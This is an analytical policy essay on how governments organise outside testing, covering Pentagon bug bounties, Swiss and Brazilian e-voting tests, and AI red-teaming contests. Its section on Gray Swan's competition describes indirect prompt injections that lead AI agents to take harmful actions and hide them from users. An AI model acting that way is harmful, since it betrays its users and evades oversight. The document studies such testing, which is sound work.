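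Critics fear that the White House could soften or alter findings to please the technology industry. Their concern has some basis, because what reportedly happened to Burns suggests that politics had already affected who ran the centre. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating work on cybersecurity weaknesses, in July, it did not include the centre among the agencies it named.

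Both could be right, because a White House that relies on the centre's findings has more reason to fund the centre and to care what it finds. No reporting so far has shown that anyone altered a finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models by August, so outsiders have little to compare with what its staff wrote.

The informality of the request is itself a problem. If a department formally moves a testing centre, outsiders can see the new reporting line and Congress can ask about it. With an informal arrangement, it may be unclear who can see a draft or ask for changes. An agency could clear up much of this by recording who receives findings before they are final and keeping every request for a change and the testers' reply.

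### A line to the legislature

Congress has tried to protect weapons testing from this kind of pressure by law. In 1983 it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon, after scandals exposed poor testing of weapons including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York air-defence gun. The military services carry out most of the tests, and the Director's office oversees them. The office's work includes a programme of cyber assessments but is much broader than red teaming, as it also covers whether weapons do their job and survive enemy fire.

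Under the U.S. Code section *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President must choose the Director without regard to party, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The President may remove the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. If the same rule had applied to CAISI, Congress would have been entitled to an official explanation for Burns's removal.

The U.S. Code also requires the Director to send an annual report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress at the same time, so the Secretary has no formal opportunity to revise it before Congress sees it. If the report is classified or restricted, Congress must also receive an unclassified, unrestricted version. A contractor that helped develop a weapon may not help set the criteria for evaluating it. Under the Code, however, the money for a test comes from the budget of the weapon being tested.

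These rules did not protect the office's staff. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered immediate cuts in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a Department of Defense memorandum. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

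The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the testing office less able to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Some posts have since returned, and GAO's figures for each part of the office add up to 45 in January 2026. The cyber assessment programme fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine.

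The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 since 2021, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had finished testing some of the weapons, cancelled some programmes and merged others. The office decided that other programmes no longer needed oversight, and it is hard to know how many of those decisions it would have made with a full staff.

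It is too early to say how much harm this has done. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. Former officials told Defense One, in *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), that the office's second opinions might get worse without making weapons less safe. But a smaller office is also less likely to discover cases where weapons did become less safe.

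The link to Congress did make the cuts harder to hide. A Senate committee requested an investigation by GAO, whose auditors could interview staff and compare the office before and after. Nobody has produced a comparable public account of the changes at CAISI. Congress also passed a law requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties.

Congress has had less success in getting the department to change course. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees wrote that the department had not justified the reorganisation or supplied an analysis that Congress had required, and that it was not meeting the new funding duty. They also reported that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The signatories oppose the cuts,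 but their complaint about funding points to a weakness in the new law, because the Secretary prepares the budget request and so first decides how much is enough. If the law had set a minimum number of staff, or let the Director send a budget straight to Congress, the Secretary would have had less room to shrink the office.

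## Recruiting testers and setting their terms

A government can hire a small team to carry out a test, as California did in 2007, or it can invite anyone who accepts its conditions. The US Defense Department has used open invitations since 2016, first for its websites and later for AI models.

### How a defence bug bounty works

Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bug bounty, ran from 18 April to 12 May 2016. The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Department of Defense, organised it. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, the team first had to settle legal questions with the department's lawyers, including whether government employees could win bounties.

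The department hired HackerOne, a San Francisco company that already ran bounties for Yahoo and Twitter. HackerOne helped recruit hackers, brought in a private firm for background checks, sorted the reports and allocated the payments. Using a contractor also reassured hackers who suspected that the department wanted their personal details for a database.

The pilot was for Americans. Reports came from 44 states and from expatriates in Japan, Germany and England, according to HackerOne's *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*. Those who earned bounties were between 14 and 53 years old. Fortune (2016) reported that the department would screen anyone who submitted a valid report, though participants could opt out of the criminal background check. Screening people only after they had found something meant far fewer checks, because most of those who registered never reported anything. It would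 have been a poor safeguard for a secret network, but the pilot covered sites that anyone could already reach.

The department gave participants legal consent to use specific techniques against five public websites, including its home page. It excluded "critical, mission-facing computer systems" from the programme, SecurityWeek reported. A team stood by to repair flaws as reports arrived, and officials had a plan in case someone attacked a system outside the scope.

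Hack the Pentagon paid only for valid, unique reports, so a hacker who found a real flaw after someone else had reported it got nothing. Awards ranged from $100 to $15,000, according to Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites*.

### The rules on disclosure

In November 2016 the department added a standing disclosure policy so that people could report flaws when no bounty was running. A later version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2016) allows only remote testing, and only as much as a researcher needs to prove that a flaw exists. Like CISA's template for civilian agencies, it bars phishing, physical entry and attacks that overload a system. It also bars researchers from copying data out of a system or submitting large numbers of poor reports.

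Under the Defense Department's policy, researchers must agree that they "will not publicly disclose any details of the vulnerability", or any information it exposes, "except upon receiving express written authorization from DoD". The policy sets no date after which they may publish without permission. CISA's template asks them only to give the agency a reasonable time for repairs before they publish. The Defense Department warns that its repairs may take longer because some of its systems support military operations. That is a good reason for a long embargo on flaws in those systems, but a weak one for indefinite silence about a public website that the department has already fixed.

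The Defense Department's policy also offers narrower legal protection than CISA's template, which treats good-faith research as authorised, because it expressly "does not grant authorization". The department makes much the same promises about legal action and third-party suits as those in the template, but it can change the terms at any time.

Other governments are stricter still. The Australian Department of Defence's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Public Policy* (2025) bans researchers from using automated vulnerability scanners or penetration testing software, and those who break the rules risk prosecution and imprisonment. Professional testers routinely use these tools, so the ban limits outside researchers to flaws they can find by hand.

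### What Hack the Pentagon cost

In the pilot, 1,410 people registered and 252 of them submitted at least one report. The U.S. Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) gives a total of 1,189 reports, of which the department judged 138 (12%) valid and unique. The fact sheet does not divide the other 1,051 into duplicates and invalid reports. A large share of duplicates would mean that many people had independently found the same flaws, in which case there were probably few others of that kind left to find.

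The pilot cost $150,000, or about $1,090 for each valid and unique finding. Roughly half went to the hackers, so the average bounty was around $540.

Ash Carter, then Defense Secretary, wrote in a post reproduced by the Belfer Center that the department's usual method, hiring a firm for a security audit and vulnerability assessment, would have cost more than $1 million. That figure and the bounty's cost measure different things, so the nearly sevenfold difference between them does not show that the bounty was that much cheaper.

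The $150,000 was the price of the contract and excluded the time of the lawyers, the officials who held daily calls and the staff who waited to make repairs. The $1 million was the department's own estimate, and neither Carter nor the U.S. Digital Service explained what the audit would have covered. An auditor can be required to work through a system methodically and record which parts appeared sound, whereas a bounty produces a list of flaws without showing which parts nobody examined.

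The bounty also depended on a lot of unpaid work. Only 117 of the 252 people who sent in reports received any money, whereas an audit firm has to pay its staff whether or not they find anything. The government saved money this way, but it may not be able to count on the same goodwill every time. This was the first chance to hack the Pentagon legally, and Carter thought many participants cared about more than the reward.

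Better evidence for the bounty is that it found 138 flaws that the department's earlier penetration tests had all missed, according to the U.S. Digital Service. Some may have appeared after those tests, but the number is large enough to suggest that a crowd notices things a small team overlooks. This is a good reason to hold a bounty as well as an audit, but the pilot could not show that a bounty can replace an audit, especially on systems that outsiders cannot reach.

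### Later bounties and the standing policy

The department soon moved to harder targets. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Building on the Lessons Learned from Hacking the Pentagon*, Carter announced Hack the Army, which covered recruiting websites that he considered more important than the static pages in the pilot. The department also contracted HackerOne and Synack. HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon Again* describes Synack's testers as privately vetted. By 2021 the Army was also inviting military researchers, as Roche (2021) reported in *Latest Hack the Army bug bounty wraps up, increasing network security*.

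Hack U.S. ran for a week in July 2022 and was open to hackers around the world. It covered the same systems as the standing disclosure policy but paid only for critical and high-severity flaws, according to HackerOne's *Announcing the Results of Hack U.S*. The table compares it with the pilot and the disclosure programme. The Hack U.S. figures come from The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities* and SecurityWeek. Those for the disclosure programme come from *Bug Bytes April 2026*, a newsletter from the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which handles the reports.

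| | Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Hack U.S., 2022 | Disclosure programme, November 2016 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 1,410 registered, 252 reported | 267 | 5,749 |
| Reports | 1,189 | 648 | 59,698 |
| Accepted | 138 valid and unique (12%) | 349 actionable (54%) | 33,086 actionable (55%) |
| Paid to researchers | About $75,000 | $110,000, including $35,000 in bonuses and awards | Usually nothing |

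The rise from 12% to 54% does not reliably measure how much more accurate hackers became, because "actionable" may be a looser standard than "valid and unique", and nearly half of the people in Hack U.S. had already taken part in the disclosure programme. The cost per finding is also hard to compare. Dividing $110,000 by 349 gives about $315, but that leaves out HackerOne's fee, and many of the 349 reports may have described flaws too minor to earn a bounty.

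DC3 labels its total of 59,698 "vulnerabilities", but that total evidently includes reports that nobody could act on. The 33,086 actionable reports are a better measure of what the department has gained. That is still about 95 times as many as Hack U.S. produced. Most were probably not very serious. CyberScoop reported that in one earlier year DC3 rated 8% of 4,013 reports as critical or high severity. But unpaid researchers do find serious flaws. In April 2026 DC3 praised one who found a way to obtain usernames and scrambled passwords, including administrators'.

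Funding for the bounties has been less secure than funding for the disclosure programme. The department dissolved the Defense Digital Service, and Hack the Pentagon passed to DC3, which has requested funding for it in the 2028 budget cycle, according to the centre's annual report (DC3, 2025). The department has to find new prize money for every bounty, whereas the disclosure programme can continue with a small staff and unpaid researchers.

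DC3 also runs a voluntary disclosure programme for defence contractors, and tells them in a leaflet that "no data is shared externally". That promise probably persuades more of them to join, but it also means the public cannot learn which contractors had weak systems.

### What payment and vetting leave out

Companies like bounties partly because they pay only for positive results, according to a survey described in eWeek's *Pentagon Bug Bounty Contest Uncovers at Least 100 Vulnerabilities*. Unlike testers on a flat fee, bounty hunters have a reason to keep looking, but they are also encouraged to choose easy targets. Someone who spends three weeks on a complicated weakness earns nothing if they fail to find it or a rival finds it first. It is safer to look for common flaws on many pages and report them fast.

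The pilot's timing fits this explanation. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, and hackers submitted 200 within six hours, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*. That is a sixth of the final total in about 1% of the pilot's duration. Some hackers may have prepared in advance, and quick discoveries can be important, so the timing alone does not show that the findings were shallow.

Sponsors can change these incentives by refusing to pay for minor flaws, as Hack U.S. did, or by offering large top prizes. They could also pay a few skilled testers for their time to study the parts of a system that the crowd has ignored. Counting findings is a bad way to judge any of these arrangements, since one flaw that lets an intruder take over a network matters more than a hundred that reveal a server's version number.

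Vetting also narrows the field. A citizens-only rule excludes most of the world's security researchers, and a criminal record check can exclude people who learned their skills by breaking the law. Others stay away because they do not want to give a defence ministry their names. Hostile governments and criminals face none of these limits, so vetted testers may not attack a system as real attackers would.

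Strictly vetting testers of a public website achieves little, because foreign attackers can visit the site anyway. Vetting makes more sense when testers will see source code or internal networks. The Pentagon has tended to let its contractors choose testers. *Hack the Pentagon For Security Researchers* (2022), from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), told researchers to sign up with companies such as Bugcrowd, HackerOne or Synack and stated that the office had no part in that process. CDAO also announced a continuous bounty, run with Bugcrowd, that was at first open only to invited researchers.

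### Open contests for attacking AI models

People can attack AI models in ordinary language, which helps make the models suitable for testing by large crowds. The White House backed a large public test at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, which a White House official described as the first public event of its kind (Mislove, 2023, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event, and eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models.

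Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They included 220 community college students. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt up to 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake or describe an invented mountain range as real. Judges awarded points, and the top three scorers won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each. The points worked much like bounties, since a participant could usually score more in that time from several easy challenges than from one hard one.

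Humane Intelligence designed the challenges with civil society groups, the White House and the companies. The companies therefore helped to set the tasks for their own models. The organisers also planned to remove obvious references to each model and its owner from the data, under terms set out in Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*. Researchers who wanted early access had to:

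- hold back their papers until 10 February 2024;
- let the "stakeholders" review each paper by 10 January;
- delete the data by 15 February.

The announcement mentioned no right to block a paper, though researchers who hoped for more data had a reason to be cautious. The organisers promised the public a full dataset a year after the event. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* records that they later released a report and what they called a "semi-public" dataset. Anonymity probably made it easier to recruit eight competitors, but it also meant that customers could not use the results to choose the safest model.

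The next year's contest required more thorough work. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, one winner explains that participants had to document flaws missing from the model card, a summary of what a model should and should not do. This rewarded evidence of a general problem over a single strange answer.

From 29 January to 27 February 2024, the Pentagon offered a total of $24,000 to people who could show that open-source chatbots were biased against legally protected groups in ways relevant to defence. ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the contest, and the Pentagon planned a second, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Participants needed no coding experience, and the Pentagon's AI chief told HSToday that the results could influence future policy.

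It is harder to set terms for paying testers to find bias than to find security flaws. A security flaw usually either works or does not, but a chatbot may give a prejudiced answer once and a fair one the next time. To show bias, a tester might have to ask the same question many times, changing only the person's race or sex. A bounty that pays for striking examples will attract them, but they may be poor evidence of how often the problem occurs.

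### Gray Swan's attack competition

A contest run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025 produced more useful measurements. It tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads them may follow them instead of its user's request. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and conceal this in its final answer to the user.

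*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

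These rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker often lacks. But they had only one turn, so the contest did not test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the contest ended, so more time would probably have produced more.

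Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several models and tasks with only small changes. Four people produced all the examples in four of those families. A large crowd may be most useful for finding testers like these, whom a sponsor could then hire for longer tests.

UK AISI and AI companies sponsored the competition and helped to design its scenarios, and the paper's authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI. This gave the companies a lot of influence over a test of their own products. Anthropic's models did best, and the model that did worst came from Google, which has no author on the paper. Gray Swan limited the room for favouritism during the contest. It gave each model a random name for each participant, and in most scenarios a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. It also published the results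 under the models' real names, which the DEF CON organisers had avoided. These measures would not reveal whether the companies had steered the choice of scenarios towards attacks that their models could resist.

The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model. Those attacks had failed against all the closed models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open models. Gray Swan was to share everything with only UK AISI and CAISI. These limits are reasonable because publishing working attacks would endanger users, but they leave the two government institutes as the main outside bodies able to check the full results.

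CAISI had a smaller part than its British counterpart. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the centre contributed to the method of analysis and would use the data to improve its own security tests. For a centre with such a small budget, this is a cheap way to get hundreds of testers, but it has to share control with the companies.

The competition has since become a regular event, with rounds throughout much of 2026. By November, AI companies were also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in the form customers use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, one of the sponsors.

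### A safe harbour for uninvited AI researchers

People who test an AI model without an invitation have much less protection. In 2024 the main developers' terms of service banned many of the methods safety researchers need, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. One of these researchers was an artist who had shown that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work.

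The paper proposed two commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. Those rules would normally require researchers to report flaws promptly and keep them private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend such researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualified for access, so that companies could not just pick researchers friendly to them.

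Criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people had done, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. This resolves the legal problem better than the technical one, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious account while the activity is going on, and the harm may be done by the time it learns that the user was malicious. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it would bring back some of the vetting that the proposal was meant to reduce.

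The evidence that fear was holding back research is suggestive but limited. It came largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors acknowledged that it left out people who had given up on such research. Still, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

Companies responded unevenly. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Researchers therefore could not know beforehand whether they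 were protected. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (2026) is a standard promise for companies to adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, waives any terms of service that would interfere with the research and agrees not to take legal action. The statement applies only to systems the company owns or controls, and only while its programme is active. Adoption is voluntary, so companies can decline, including those with the most to hide.

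Governments would have to protect testers from criminal charges, since a company can give up its own right to sue but cannot stop a prosecutor. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is a better fit for researchers who break into accounts than for those who test chatbots for bias, and some tests, such as those that produce illegal images, could be crimes. Longpre and colleagues suggest that legislation may be necessary to guarantee protection in such cases. In 2016 Carter planned to use the Pentagon's purchasing rules to encourage contractors to open their systems to outside testers. An agency buying an AI model could similarly require the developer to offer a safe harbour.

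## Choosing what is tested

Even with legal protection and plenty of time, testers will miss a weakness that the rules put off limits. California's 2007 rules left out county procedures, so nobody learned whether those procedures would have stopped an attack. The sponsor makes these choices before testing begins, sometimes after bargaining with the system owner, and they are easy to overlook once the results are out. The table lists the main choices.

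| Choice | What to settle | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which product, and which of the services around it | The weakest part belongs to an organisation that did not take part |
| Version | The release in use or the next one | The owner changes the system but keeps citing the old result |
| Attacks | Which methods testers may use | The rules exclude the methods a real attacker would try first |
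| Proof | What counts as a finding | Someone reports a serious flaw and the organisers rule it out of scope |
| Harms | Which kinds of damage matter, and to whom | People who use the system cannot find their problem in the report |
| Comparison | Which other products to measure, and how | The sponsor picks the measures after seeing the scores |

Every test needs limits, so these signs do not prove bad faith, but they change what a clean result means, as Switzerland found in 2019.

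### The Swiss e-voting test

Swiss cantons have run trials of online voting since 2004, and 15 of them have let part of their electorate use it in federal votes. By early 2019 only Swiss Post, the national postal service, was still developing a new system, using software from the Spanish company Scytl. Its existing system let voters check that the server had recorded their choices correctly, and up to half the electorate could use it. The new version was also meant to prove that the final count was correct. This combination, called complete verifiability, was a condition for offering online voting to everyone.

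The federal government and the cantons had agreed in April 2017 to put any such system through a public intrusion test, in which outsiders try to break in. An accredited body already ran an intrusion test as part of certification, but the public version would bring in many more people, as the Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains. The authorities contributed 250,000 Swiss francs, according to the official final report, Bundeskanzlei's *Vote électronique* (2019). Of this, 150,000 francs went to Swiss Post and 100,000 to SCRT, a security firm the authorities hired to register participants and judge their reports. Swiss Post offered rewards of 100 to 50,000 francs for each useful report.

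Staatskanzlei Freiburg's *Anforderungen von Bund und Kantonen zu öffentlichen Intrusionstests* (2019) sets out the joint federal and cantonal rules, which were generous in some ways. The test had to last at least four weeks, the length of a real voting period, and anyone in the world could take part. Participants could try to alter votes, read them or bypass the system's protections. They could publish their findings, although Swiss Post could make them wait until it had decided how to deal with a flaw. The test system matched the planned one, except that Swiss Post had switched off a tool that blocked suspicious internet addresses, to avoid hindering the testers.

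But the rules excluded:

- attacks that overload the system so that nobody can vote;
- fake messages that trick people into departing from the normal procedure;
- changes to votes that a voter could detect with the system's own checks;
- malware on voters' devices that reads their votes;
- attacks on Swiss Post's unrelated services or on the system for sending out voting cards electronically.

Computers belonging to the cantons and the printers were also off limits. Participants who attacked an excluded target lost their protection from prosecution.

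Kanton Freiburg said the cantons and printers were excluded because they were not taking part, so nobody could consent on their behalf. It said overload attacks were excluded because they would have disrupted the test and officials expected to learn nothing new from them. Each reason is sensible, but together the exclusions covered a large part of the process a vote goes through. The printers mattered because they produced the paper sheets of secret codes that voters used to check their votes. A dishonest printer working with a dishonest server could have shown voters the codes they expected, whatever vote the server had recorded.

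The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. Of the 3,186 people from 137 countries who registered, 822 obtained voting cards; only 1,090 people or teams logged in. Eighty people sent in 173 reports. SCRT confirmed 16 of them, all in the lowest category, which covers departures from good security practice. Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total for the confirmed reports. Nobody broke into the system, changed a vote or broke the secrecy of the ballot.

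Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) described the public test as targeted attacks by around 3,200 international IT experts. This was an exaggeration, because about two-thirds of those who registered never logged in, and the Bundeskanzlei assumed that some participants were just interested citizens. Judging a public test requires knowing how many people did any testing and how skilled they were.

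### The flaws outside the test

Swiss law also required Swiss Post to publish its source code, which it did on 7 February. Researchers who wanted the code from Swiss Post had to accept a nondisclosure agreement that barred them from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. Copies also circulated online, and Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague worked from one and stayed out of the test. Lewis told the security company PortSwigger that signing the agreement would have been unethical because the public had a right to know about critical problems in its voting system.

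On 12 March, with the test still running, Lewis, Pereira and Teague published their first report, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. They examined the step in which servers shuffle the encrypted votes before decrypting them, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Someone controlling a server could use this step to replace votes, so each server must give a mathematical proof that the votes that came out were the same ones that went in. The proof is sound only if nobody knows a hidden relationship between certain numbers used in it. Swiss Post's system gave no evidence of how it had produced those numbers, so someone controlling a server might know the relationship, which would let them change votes and still produce a proof that passed.

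*How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes another mistake in the proof that a voter's device has prepared its vote correctly. In simplified form, the device must show that F = Eᵏ, where E is the encrypted vote and k is a secret number. It sends two numbers, c and z. The server calculates B = Eᶻ/Fᶜ and accepts the proof if c is the hash of F and B. A hash is the output of a function that scrambles its inputs unpredictably. This one should also have included E. Because it doesn't, a dishonest device can choose F and B, calculate c, pick z and then solve for E = (B·Fᶜ)^(1/z). The server accepts the proof even though F is not Eᵏ.

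A device infected with malware could use this gap to send a nonsense vote and still get back the codes the voter expected, so she would believe her vote had counted. The mistake also affected the older system, which four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because nonsense votes would have shown up when officials decrypted the ballot box. The researchers found a similar gap in the proof that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly.

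The proofs were supposed to expose cheating by someone already in control of a server, so a test that asked outsiders to break in was a poor way to check them. Swiss Post first responded, in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, that the shuffling error did not by itself let anyone into the system, which was true but missed the purpose of the proofs.

Swiss Post then accepted that the code contained three critical errors and withdrew its system from the vote of 19 May. Haines and colleagues report that no version was used in the federal elections that October either. The Bundeskanzlei still counted the three flaws as outside the test, because the researchers had not demonstrated them by attacking the running system. Under its rules, the test therefore ended without a serious finding, even though the system was unfit for use.

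Lewis called the test a publicity stunt. That fairly describes how Swiss Post announced the results, but it is too harsh on the Swiss approach as a whole. The authorities that set the narrow test also required open code, and Haines and colleagues credit that requirement with the discovery of the flaws. Publicity about the test probably drew more people to the code. Swiss Post had received 84 reports on the code by the time it suspended the system, and it accepted 28 of them, including the three critical ones. The mistake was to give priority to attacks on the running system and treat the study of its design as preparation.

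### What Switzerland changed

The Federal Chancellery ordered a new review of the older system and gave part of it to Teague and Pereira, according to its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. Hiring two of its sharpest critics was a better response than only widening the next contest, because they could examine the design without needing Swiss Post's permission to publish. On 26 June 2019, the federal government told the Chancellery to redesign the e-voting trials with the cantons.

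The Federal Chancellery (2022) later issued an ordinance under which the Chancellery itself commissions independent experts to examine the cryptographic design, the software, the security of the infrastructure and its protection against intruders. An outsider's failure to break in now settles only whether the infrastructure is protected against intruders.

The public tests have continued, with larger rewards. Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test* lists a reward of up to 250,000 francs for altering votes without detection. Swiss Post has also published the essential parts of the system for anyone to study.

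In the latest test, from 6 to 24 July 2026, Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers more ways to examine the system in detail. Visitors used 5,479 internet addresses in 107 countries, about twice as many addresses as in 2025, though one person can use several. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports that Swiss Post confirmed six of 85 reports and paid out about 38,000 francs. One high-severity flaw could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes themselves.

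Swiss Post again announced that its digital ballot box had withstood the attacks. The claim is more reassuring than in 2019, mainly because of the separate examinations of the design and code. The test itself was shorter.

### Brazil's public tests

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has invited outsiders to test its voting machines since 2009. The court runs the elections and develops the machines' software, so it both sponsors the tests and owns the system being tested. Participants must submit a plan of attack for approval and then have only a few days to carry it out. They may study the source code beforehand, but under the court's supervision.

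Diego Aranha, a computer scientist who has taken part in the tests and become one of their best-known critics, has shown both their value and their limits. In 2012 his team discovered that the voting machine shuffled its stored votes using a sequence based on the time of day, so an attacker could restore their order and threaten ballot secrecy. In 2017 his team found encryption keys in the source code and used them to run altered software on a machine. The court repaired the flaws it learned about. Critics object that real attackers do not need approval for their plans and can take months.

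Brazil did better than Switzerland in one respect, because testers could use what they learned from the code in an official attack. Switzerland published its code openly, which exposed it to many more people, including some who did not want to take part in the official test. A sponsor could combine the two by publishing the code, paying for flaws that people find by reading it, and letting testers try the most serious flaws on a working machine.

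### Which harms count in an AI test

A voting system has fairly clear ways to fail, such as a vote being changed or exposed. With a chatbot, the sponsor must first decide what counts as failure. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and note that the public usually gets involved only after a company has built its system. Volunteers can then help find faults, but they have little say in how the system was designed.

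NIST chose deliberately ordinary harms for the 2024 pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe the exercise, which some of them helped to run. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 people, and any adult living in the United States could join. In September and October they attacked three language models, trying to make:

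- a meal planner give harmful advice about food;
- a travel adviser get facts wrong or suggest nonsensical trips;
- a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

The last task can stand in for a more serious one, because a model that reveals a film's ending after its operator has told it not to might also be persuaded to reveal a customer's details. Such tasks let a government recruit widely without teaching people to do anything dangerous, and ordinary users are good judges of a bad meal plan. But success at keeping a plot secret is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with a weapon. NIST's report on the pilot covers seven applications from five organisations and came out on 13 November 2025, as NIST's *Search Publications* shows. That was about a year after the exercise, and companies release new models every few months.

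The 30 highest scorers from the pilot were then eligible for a smaller exercise at a security conference in October 2024. NIST never published its report on this exercise. The participants attacked products from four companies in six categories of risk. They also judged how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks was as a guide for testers. Having testers review the list is a good idea, because those who work from an official list are likely to miss any harm that is not on it. The choice of products was less independent, since the companies had applied to take part and a firm with a weak product could choose not to apply.

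In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence on a challenge about bias in nine countries and languages, with participants online and in person. Kennedy and colleagues argue that general lists of harms do not fit local customs well and that developers' own teams tend to favour the developers' categories. A model might refuse to write an insult in English but repeat a stereotype in Thai or Malay that an American tester would not recognise. The Singapore government planned to use the results to build further tests.

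These are the organisers' own assessments, and they do not establish that public testers find more than a good professional team would. But a team in one country probably could not test for bias across many languages on its own.

### The turn towards security

In 2025 the American and British governments moved their AI testing away from social harms. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. When the US institute became CAISI that June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed it towards demonstrable risks, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

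In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. The framework is voluntary, but companies and testers use NIST's lists to decide what to look for, as the testers at the 2024 conference did. Deleting an entry therefore gives them less reason to test for it, though they are still free to do so.

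There is a good case for a narrow scope. Government testers have secret information and early access, so they can check whether an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen. A university cannot easily do that, but it can test a released chatbot for prejudice. CAISI's $10 million a year would also be too little to test thoroughly for every harm. Security findings are often easier to agree on because an attack program either takes over its target or fails, whereas an official who labels a statement misinformation may be making a political judgement that the next government will reverse.

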